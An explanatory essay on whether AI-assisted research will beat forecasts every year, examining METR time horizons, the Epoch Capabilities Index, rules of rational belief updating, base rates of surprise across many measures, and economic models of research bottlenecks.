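# Will AI-assisted research produce surprising gains every year, and can the pace of advance be forecast?

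## What the claim says and how it could be tested

AI-assisted research is research that people direct and AI systems help carry out. Many observers argue that it will, every year, advance science and technology faster than people expect.

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In February, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the equivalent task length for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative and that she would now guess more than 100 hours.

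Other close observers report similar experiences. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two models that performed well above its author's expectations. The author was ready to attribute this to ordinary variation until the next model did the same.

### The argument

Spelled out, the claim rests on three premises:

1. AI raises the amount of research effort, or its productivity.
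2. More effective effort yields faster advance.
3. Forecasters have not already allowed for this.

If all three hold, results should keep beating forecasts. But any of them can fail while the others stand.

AI can increase the effort that goes into research without speeding up the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) distinguishes the inputs to AI research (coding agents, data, labour, computing power) from the research process and from the outputs, meaning better models. The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62 percent in a month. Because this figure measures an input, we can't tell from it how much sooner the next model will arrive.

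People tend to skip the premise about forecasters, but without it the claim is only that progress will be fast. If everyone expects AI to double the speed of research and it does, nobody is surprised. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives a reason to think that forecasters do underestimate progress, which is that they extrapolate from what AI systems can already do and so miss abilities that have yet to appear. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do that omits programming, mathematics and question answering. This is a good argument against extrapolating from current abilities, but it has less force against a forecaster who has read it and adjusted. Cotra had adjusted a little. She forecast 24 hours, although the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20, because recent progress looked faster.

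A surprising gain supports the whole argument only if AI assistance helped to produce it. A gain can also beat forecasts because companies spent more on computing power, or because somebody had a good idea without AI's help.

### Terms, and three shapes of progress

A *gain* is an improvement on a stated measure, such as a test score, a price or a count of proved theorems. A *surprise* is an outcome to which a forecast made beforehand gave a low probability. By that standard, the February figure of 12 hours was not yet a surprise for Cotra. Her forecast for the end of the year had a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40, and 12 hours in February contradicted neither. She did change her view of where the year would end. But even a December figure just above 40 hours would hardly be a surprise, because she had given about a one-in-five chance to a figure above 40.

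The *speed-up factor* is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a named earlier period. The choice of period matters because progress can be twice as fast as in 2023 but no faster than last year. *Acceleration* is an increase in the rate of progress, so fast progress at a steady rate is not acceleration. A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a defined set of comparable past cases. If 4 of 50 comparable technologies had leapt ahead of their trend, the base rate would be 8 percent, though the choice of those 50 could be disputed.

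The table below shows an invented measure that starts at 1 and doubles in the first year. Each cell gives the level at the end of the year, with the speed-up factor relative to year 1 in brackets.

| Year | Steady exponential growth | One-time rise in speed | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1×) | 2 (1×) | 2 (1×) |
| 2 | 4 (1×) | 4 (1×) | 4.8 (1.25×) |
| 3 | 8 (1×) | 16 (2×) | 13 (1.5×) |
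| 4 | 16 (1×) | 64 (2×) | 45 (1.75×) |
| 5 | 32 (1×) | 256 (2×) | 181 (2×) |

Even steady growth looks dramatic. A measure that doubles once a year gains 1 point in the first year and 16 in the fifth. Someone who expected a gain of one point every year would guess too low from year 2 on, while someone who expected a doubling would always be right. Under the one-time rise, the doubling forecast is too low in year 3, but a forecaster who then switches to two doublings a year is right again from year 4. Under continuing acceleration, a forecaster who always assumes last year's speed falls about 16 percent short every year.

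The level reached after five years is not enough to distinguish the two faster patterns, and the one-time rise even ends higher. Distinguishing them requires measuring the rate in each year. In year 2 the rate is 4.8 with acceleration and 4 without it, a difference that few measures of AI are precise enough to detect. All of these paths remain possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself.

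### How researchers measure AI progress

The most common measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which an AI system earns a score. A benchmark can measure little further improvement once scores approach the maximum. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best result on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026, so the test can show at most six more percentage points of improvement.

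When someone replaces a test with a harder one, the new scores are not on the same scale as the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates the problem using speech recognition. Someone might have used the 2013 scores to estimate how good speech recognition would be in 2015, but could not have used them to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

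The points on a benchmark are also not equal in size. Todd admits that he had not fully appreciated that a move from 2 to 4 percent can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Lewis (2026) goes much further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no scale with equal units. Temperature does have one, since each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. If he is right, the question "how fast is AI improving?" has an answer only for a particular measure.

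**The time horizon.** To address this problem, METR rates tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the suite has 228 tasks, and that METR lacked usable human times for 29 percent of them and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI system attempts every task about six times, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure.

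Next comes the success curve. For each AI system METR fits

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the probability of success and *t* the human time for the task. A higher α means a more able system; β says how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂(*t*) = α/β. Take α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, invented figures: log₂(*t*) is 7, and the horizon is 128 minutes. For the 80% horizon the left side is 1.39, and the same system's horizon drops to about 26 minutes.

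Both numbers are calculated from the same two parameters, so they are not independent evidence. METR (2026) notes that better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The system's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week, rather than someone who already knows the code.

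For research, the kind of task matters more than any of this. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have to be tidy enough to score automatically. The 2025 paper rated tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. According to Second Thoughts, the paper's longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

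The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with each doubling of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold jumps. They do not dispute the exponential rise. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not build in the trend.

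The problem at the long end is different. METR has few very long tasks, so its 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, and it calls any measurement above 16 hours on the current suite unreliable. Cotra also worries that one person's working time may overstate how hard a long job is, because a month of software work usually splits into pieces that several people could do at once. A colleague of hers has proposed using the calendar time of a large team instead. If he is right, horizons measured in solo time should start to grow faster than exponentially at about their present lengths, and part of any acceleration on the chart would come from how task length is measured.

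Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate each test-taker's ability and each test item's difficulty together, from the results alone. Here the test-takers are AI models and the items come from the benchmarks. In the simplest version, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. A new model doesn't have to be run on the old, easy benchmarks, as long as enough other models have been run on both old and new ones to link them.

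Nguyen and Fithian note that because the ECI has no outside unit such as human time, it can combine many benchmarks, but a given score is harder to interpret. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would change none of its predictions. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and twice the score does not mean twice the capability. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Lewis's doubt about whether equal differences mean equal improvements applies here too. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

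### Three questions that people run together

How fast AI improves, how fast AI-assisted science and technology improve, and how fast the economy benefits are separate questions. People switch between them within a paragraph and often use evidence on one as evidence on another.

The time horizon and the ECI measure AI itself. The natural measures of progress in science and technology are results outside AI, such as theorems, drugs or the price of a battery, and a model that can write a browser in a day may not affect any of them. Economic effects are even less directly tied to AI capabilities. Todd thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, but agrees with most forecasters that no large effect on GDP or employment has shown up so far.

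A 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu shows how many steps lie between AI's abilities and their effect on the economy. As Erdil reconstructs it, language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks by wage bill, and automating would be profitable for 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent of tasks. Labour makes up half the cost of these tasks, so saving 30 percent on labour cuts their total cost by 15 percent and raises productivity on them by 17.6 percent. Across the whole economy, the gain is 4.6 percent of 17.6 percent, or about 0.8 percent, close to Acemoglu's own figure of 0.7 percent over ten years. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects to holding the list of tasks AI can do nearly fixed for a decade. They therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve, although the number they argue about is economic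 output.

### What a test needs

Testing the claim requires choosing a measure, because the same few months of progress can look surprising on one measure and unremarkable on another. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, caused alarm with a horizon of around 16 hours at 50 percent success. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was close to trend on the ECI and that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses another measure, the work that AI agents do inside OpenAI. He reports that task lengths at 80 percent success grew much more slowly there from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

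Even a named measure can change after a forecast is made. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Whoever scores Cotra's January forecast will have to decide which set of tasks it refers to.

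It also has to specify whose forecast the gains must beat, because the same growth could exceed one forecast and fall short of another. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two had passed $100 billion by July. His own median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of the year was $225 billion, and he thinks it may prove too high.

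The same pattern appears among people who follow AI professionally. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November METR estimated AI progress at Anthropic to be roughly twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the implied contribution of AI "very unexpected". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was surprised only that so many others found the result surprising.

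The test also needs the date each forecast was made and the date it falls due. Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and that their "six months" was best read as six to 18 months. Without dates, a scorer would miss that error and count them as right. Cotra held one view in January and another in February, so a scorer who chose between them afterwards could make her seem more or less surprised.

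Testing whether surprising gains come "every year" also requires choosing the measures before the year begins. There are dozens of AI benchmarks, and in any year some will beat their forecasts by a wide margin while others lag, so anyone who chooses afterward will find a surprise. The results must also include the measures that came in on or below trend.

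## Whether a forecaster can expect to be surprised

Suppose a forecaster chooses a benchmark and writes down, before the year begins, a forecast that its score will rise by 10 points. She adds that gains have exceeded her forecasts three years running and that she expects this year's to do so again, by about 5 points. But then she expects a rise of 15 points, so 10 isn't her real forecast. If she changes it to 15 and still expects the result to be higher, she has the same problem. She can stop revising only when she reaches a number that she expects to be right on average.

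This creates a difficulty for the claim that AI-assisted research will produce surprising gains every year. A forecaster who believes this seems obliged to raise their forecasts until they no longer expect the gains to be surprising.

### The rule behind the puzzle

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule its name: the probability that someone holds today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the evidence. The derivation takes two lines. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so

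P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)
= P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not-E) · P(not-E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The last line is an average of the two probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by her chance of ending up there.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that an AI system will prove some famous conjecture by the end of next year. A new model comes out in June, and she thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being impressive, which would raise her forecast to 40 percent. She then has to drop to 15 percent if the model disappoints, because 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30. If she would stay at 30 percent after a disappointing model, her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average 36 percent, so she should forecast 36 percent today.

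In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to fear of AI. People try a new model such as GPT-4, find it better than the last one, and become more worried. Carlsmith grants that this makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, or if they got other unexpected evidence, such as experts quitting their jobs. If they had expected the improvement, the new model gives them little reason to change their minds. Carlsmith therefore advises asking how worried we will feel once we can see advanced AI up close, and worrying that much now.

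The rule only requires one person's probabilities to be consistent with each other. A forecaster with a bad model of AI progress can follow it and still guess too low five years in a row. She can also expect other people to be surprised. If she forecasts a rise of 20 points, she can consistently predict that everybody who forecast 10 will be surprised. So she can coherently believe that AI will beat other people's forecasts every year, but not that it will beat her own.

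### Direction and size

A calibrated forecaster can estimate how large her errors will be on average, but not which way they will lean. If her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, she expects to miss by about 8 points in a typical year, upward half the time. If AI progress is hard to forecast, she should expect large misses. If they never came, she would have overstated her uncertainty.

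Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out exactly how much a rational forecaster should expect to change her mind. They measure movement by squaring every change in her probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 percent and zero when she is sure. Their result is that expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives. For a single step from probability *p* to probability *q*, the difference between the two is

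(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Since *q* must average out to *p*, the right-hand side averages out to zero.

A forecaster can know on the first day how much to expect her forecast to move, even though she doesn't know what the news will be. If she gives an event a 30 percent chance, her uncertainty starts at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and falls to zero once the answer is known, so her expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in her forecast, is 0.21. If the answer arrives all at once, her forecast has a 30 percent chance of rising by 0.7 and a 70 percent chance of falling by 0.3, which gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The total is the same if news halfway through the year first moves her to either 50 percent or 10 percent, with equal chances. That step contributes 0.04, and the remaining uncertainty is either 0.25 or 0.09, which averages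 0.17.

A forecaster can revise in the same direction many times without making a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who loses the election if he makes a single gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and a gaffe would reduce them to zero. The AI equivalent is a forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance to ten more quarters of progress without a stall, and who thinks a stall is equally likely in each quarter if none has happened yet. If progress never stalls, her forecast rises from 50 to 54 to 57 percent and eventually to 100. She has then revised upward ten times in a row, and from the start she had an even chance of doing so. Her total movement, the sum of her squared revisions, is only about 0.026, compared with an expected 0.25, because the expected figure also includes the large drops in the cases where progress does stall.

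So a single run of small revisions can't show that a forecaster updates too slowly, but very large total movement can show that her forecasts swing too much. By the simplest version of the test, a forecaster who starts at 50 percent and updates correctly has at most a 5 percent chance of total movement of 5 or more. A more complicated proof lowers that threshold from 5 to about 2.

Many AI forecasts are dates or scores, and the test needs more information for these. The expected squared movement in an expected value equals the expected fall in variance, so a scorer has to know how uncertain the forecaster was to begin with. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, whose median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's November report on Anthropic. A three-year revision is enormous for someone who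 was sure of the date to within a year, but unremarkable for someone who had thought anything between 2026 and 2045 quite possible.

### Many measures, some surprise

All this concerns one forecast at a time. People who follow AI watch dozens of measures, and that changes the odds a great deal.

Suppose someone follows 37 measures, has a calibrated forecast for each, and counts a result as surprising if it lands in the top 5 percent of the forecast distribution. If the measures are independent, the chance of no surprises in a given year is 0.95 to the power of 37, or about 15 percent. The chance of at least one surprising gain is therefore about 85 percent, even if AI contributes nothing and progress does not speed up. With 100 measures, that chance is above 99 percent, and the chance of a surprise in every one of ten successive years is about 94 percent.

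The forecaster also has an 85 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 37 measures land in the bottom 5 percent of its forecast. On average she should see 1.85 surprising gains and 1.85 surprising shortfalls a year. Comparing the number of surprises in each direction with these averages tests the forecasts better than asking whether a surprise occurred. If eight measures landed in their top 5 percent and none in their bottom 5 percent, she should suspect the forecasts, because calibrated forecasts for independent measures would produce eight or more surprising gains in fewer than one year in a thousand.

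But measures of AI aren't independent. If all 37 moved in lockstep, the chance of a surprising gain in a given year would fall from 85 percent to 5 percent, and when one came, all 37 measures would show it. If they formed six groups, each moving as one, the chance would be about 26 percent. The average number of surprises is 1.85 a year in every case, but correlation concentrates them in fewer years.

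There is evidence of such clustering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found strong evidence of faster progress on three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On all three, the data fit best with one trend for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. A person counting surprises might record three here, but they look like three effects of one development. Correlation also weakens the test of eight against none, since a good forecaster who missed one common cause would fail it.

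Selective attention makes surprises seem more common than they are. Someone who hears only about results that beat forecasts will hear of one in most years, even when as many fall short. Record scores also tend to overstate ability, because the top model on a noisy chart is partly there by luck. If ten models are equally able and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will on average be nearly 8 points above their true level.

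According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's chart did a lot to create the impression that progress had sped up in early 2026, especially its score for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When Claude Mythos Preview later set another record, Marcus described a panicked "pile of tweets", and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had broken the graph. Marcus replied that there was still plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks if 80 percent success was required. Naam's figures on the work that AI does inside OpenAI, by contrast, fell below the forecasts.

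### A lasting speed-up and repeated surprise

AI progress may have become faster, though, and this is what most people who make the claim mean. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's AECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to METR's report as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

If progress continues at exactly 1.9 times the old rate, a forecaster who extends the old trend expects one year's worth of old-rate progress and sees 1.9, so after twelve months her forecast is 0.9 years of progress short. Her later shortfalls depend on how she responds. The table shows the shortfall at the end of each year, in years of progress at the old rate.

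| What the forecaster does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original trend line | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Starts again from the latest score, at the old rate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Starts again, and closes half the gap in her rate each year | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Starts again, at the new rate | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who starts from the latest score each year but still assumes the old rate of progress will find every year that AI is further along than she expected, as the claim describes. If she also corrects the rate, the surprises end after one year, even though progress is still almost twice as fast as it used to be. To surprise her after that, progress has to speed up again by more than she allowed for, and it has to keep doing so to surprise her every year.

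Correcting the rate takes time, however, because a single high score could reflect either a new trend or measurement error. Suppose each measurement has an error equivalent to 0.3 years of progress. After three months, the progress predicted by the old and new rates differs by only about 0.23 years, which is less than the error. After a year, the difference is three times the error. A careful forecaster will therefore be late in recognising a real speed-up, partly because it is prudent to wait for more measurements.

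In spring 2026, Todd faced this problem with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of the year. The growth rate of total AI revenue was also heading towards ten times a year, but partly because Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger share of the total. Once Anthropic earned most of the revenue, it might keep growing at ten times a year, which would be an acceleration for AI as a whole, or it might slow to OpenAI's rate because it would have little market share left to take. Todd proposed to watch for another three to six months.

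The speed-up in METR's report did surprise people in the strict sense. According to Zvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had given about a 4 percent chance that trends would accelerate as they did. But his scenario already had AI speeding up AI research, and Lifland, who also works on these forecasts, puts the acceleration METR reported five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who expects acceleration can still be surprised by its timing. She will be surprised again next year only if the acceleration also gets ahead of her revised forecast.

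### Lopsided years

Progress could be uneven, with small improvements in most years and a breakthrough in a few. Suppose that each year a score has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of rising by 28, for an average of 12. A forecaster who predicts 12 every year will be 4 points too high in most years and 16 points too low in the others. Her errors average zero, but she can still expect to be disappointed in most years. About a third of five-year stretches would contain no breakthrough, and she might wrongly conclude from such a stretch that she had been too optimistic.

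For progress to beat her forecast nearly every year, the possible outcomes have to be skewed the other way. Suppose the score rises by 11 points in nine years out of ten and by 1 point in the tenth, when a war or a ban on new models interrupts progress. Her forecast is the average, 10 points, so the result usually beats it by a point. She can coherently expect this if she worries about interruptions, but an 11-point rise wouldn't surprise her, because she gave it a 90 percent chance.

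Skew does affect how forecasts should be scored. Forecasters often state a median, the value they think equally likely to prove too high or too low. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, the average lies above the median. In Cotra's January forecast for the time horizon, for example, the 20th and 80th percentiles, about 15 and 40 hours, lie at nearly equal ratios from her central guess of 24. If her uncertainty was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her average was about 28 hours. If many such medians were subtracted from the results in hours, progress would exceed the forecasts on average even if every forecast was perfectly calibrated. Measuring the differences in doublings instead removes this effect.

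### People who do not update

The more serious objection is that real people don't follow the rule. If they cling to old views, an outsider can predict that progress will exceed their forecasts and surprise them.

Zvi makes this accusation about people's reaction to METR's report. He sees "people fixing their failure to update previously" and asks what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find. In his other post on the report, he notes that Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model six weeks earlier, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He concludes that anyone who made a major revision to their views in November had made a mistake earlier.

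That criticism applies the expected-evidence rule, and whether it is fair depends on how predictable the report was. Say someone would put 70 percent on superhuman AI researchers by 2028 if METR confirmed a large speed-up, and 20 percent if it didn't. If she thought confirmation was 95 percent likely, she should already have been at 67.5 percent, and a big jump in November would show that her earlier estimate was wrong. If she thought it was 60 percent likely, she should have been at 50 percent, and a 20-point jump would be the correct response to the confirmation. Companies have reasons to exaggerate, so confirmation by outsiders can be informative even when the company has already made the same claim.

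Zvi's own evidence is consistent with the milder reading. He writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Greenblatt said so in January, his forecast was wrong, but the accusation is fair if he still thought so in October, when he had the system card. The report was also weak evidence for readers who couldn't see what it was based on. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who found that it "is missing too much", and Cotra called for far more and better concrete evidence. Zvi also worries that some people have overcorrected and now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

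Research on how people revise their beliefs finds that they sometimes move too much and sometimes too little. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) shows, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

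If this holds for AI, observers will overreact to each week's demonstration and underreact to a solid measurement showing that the rate of progress has changed. Both errors would feel like constant surprise to the people making them. But only underreaction makes forecasts lag behind a real speed-up, and someone who has just overreacted to good news should find the next results disappointing. A prediction of surprising gains every year therefore requires more than the general claim that "people don't update". It requires that particular people keep underreacting to strong evidence of speed, even after it has surprised them before.

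### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that AI will produce surprising gains every year is trivial if it means only that some measure will beat its forecast by a wide margin. With enough fairly independent measures, that would happen every year even if forecasters were calibrated and progress were steady, and some measure would also fall far short of its forecast every year.

The prediction of surprising gains every year can also mean that AI assistance makes research faster than it used to be, or faster every year. Either could be true without surprising anyone. The evidence for it is the measured rate of progress, together with some reason to think that AI caused the change. People's surprise is very weak evidence of either the rate or its cause.

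Finally, it can mean that forecasts will keep coming out too low, which is a criticism of the forecasters. Forecasters can't believe this about their own current forecasts without contradicting themselves. Supporting the criticism against others requires a record of their predictions, with dates and probabilities. The results must land near the top of the stated range much more often than those probabilities imply, and across enough separate developments that one missed cause can't explain them all.

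## How AI assistance becomes faster research, and what limits it

Research will surprise forecasters year after year only if it keeps getting faster, because they can adjust to a single rise in speed. Economists' standard model of how research effort turns into progress shows what continued acceleration would require.

### From effort to growth

The model, known as the idea production function, is

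growth = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology on some measure, such as the density of transistors on a computer chip, and growth is A's annual percentage increase. S is research effort, which economists measure by the number of researchers or by spending adjusted for prices. The constant δ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort helps when it is all applied at the same time. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers would double growth. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why λ may be lower than 1. A second factory that copies the first can double output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

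The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as technology advances. (It is unrelated to the β in METR's success curve.) With β = 0, a given effort would always produce the same percentage growth. With β = 1, that percentage would halve each time A doubled.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and AI doubles research effort overnight. Growth in technology rises by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, then falls back because technology reaches higher levels sooner and progress is harder there. How fast it falls depends on β. Suppose β is 1.5 and effort was already growing by 20 percent a year, which gives steady growth in technology of 10 percent a year. The doubling lifts that growth to 16.8 percent. After five years it is down to 12.4 percent, and after ten years it is 11 percent. Technology ends up 41 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been, which is a lead of about three and a half years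 that does not widen further.

Growth would stay at 16.8 percent only if effort grew by 34 percent every year instead of 20. For growth to be faster each year than the last, the growth rate of effort would have to keep rising too. AI systems that doubled effective research effort every year would eventually produce very fast but steady progress.

### How much harder ideas get

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially, while research productivity, the growth that each unit of effort produces, was falling sharply. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.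 The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), covering an earlier version of the paper, gives the annual decline in the chip industry's research productivity as 6.8 percent.

Across the whole economy, the number of researchers has similarly multiplied while productivity growth has fluctuated only slightly, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2020). A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States.

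A post at Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, and it would be odd if that took no more effort than the first. This is a fair complaint about the baseline, since technology need not grow exponentially. But people who forecast AI do extrapolate exponential trends, and the finding that staying on such a trend has taken ever more effort still applies to their forecasts.

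Chip research remained very rewarding even as ideas got much harder to find, though people often cite the finding as evidence that returns to research are poor. At 6.8 percent a year, an 18-fold decline in research productivity takes a little over 40 years. In that time chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of density, which in the model means that λ/β was about 5. The size of that ratio becomes decisive once AI does the research itself.

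### Work that AI does not speed up

So far AI has simply doubled research effort by assumption. In practice it speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest alone, and the part it leaves alone is a bottleneck. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a whole project can get, which programmers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 80 of them are spent on work that AI does ten times faster, such as writing code and analysing data. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold.

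If AI makes 80 percent of the work on a project ten times faster, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster, and the untouched 20 percent takes up 71 percent of the remaining time. Doubling AI's speed on its part would raise the overall speed-up only to 4.2, while extending the tenfold speed-up to 90 percent of the original work would raise it to 5.3. For the same reason, a researcher can truthfully report that AI makes her ten times faster at coding, but if coding was 30 percent of her project, the whole project goes only 1.4 times faster.

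Making every project 3.6 times faster also raises growth more than running 3.6 times as many projects side by side. Finishing projects sooner adds no duplicated work, so growth can rise almost in proportion to the speed-up. Adding parallel projects does duplicate some work, which λ accounts for, and with λ = 0.75 growth rises only 2.6-fold.

### Moving money to the slow steps

The bottleneck formula assumes that a laboratory keeps dividing its people and money as before, but a sensible laboratory would move them to the slow steps. Benjamin Jones (2025) allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, which models research as many tasks. People can do all of them, machines (including AI) can do some, and the laboratory splits a fixed budget to make the most progress.

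A parameter θ sets how badly weak results on one task hold back the rest. At θ = 1 the tasks simply add up and there are no bottlenecks. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the worst task comes to determine everything. At θ = −1 the overall result is the harmonic mean of the tasks, which is how Amdahl's law averages them too. With that value and a free choice of where to spend, the formula becomes

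overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/√k)²

where *s* is now the share of spending that goes on the tasks AI speeds up. If 80 percent of spending goes on tasks that become ten times more productive, research goes 4.9 times faster rather than 3.6. The ceiling rises from 5 to 25.

Jones starts from a less favourable position. Salaries make up about two-thirds of research and development spending, so machines of every kind account for about a third. If those machines became infinitely productive at what they already do, research would speed up 2.25-fold. If AI could improve only half of them, because the rest are telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, research would speed up 1.44-fold.

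Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. The table gives the ceilings for θ = −1, assuming machines are infinitely good at every task they perform.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25× |
| 25% | 4× |
| 50% | 9× |
| 75% | 36× |
| 90% | 225× |

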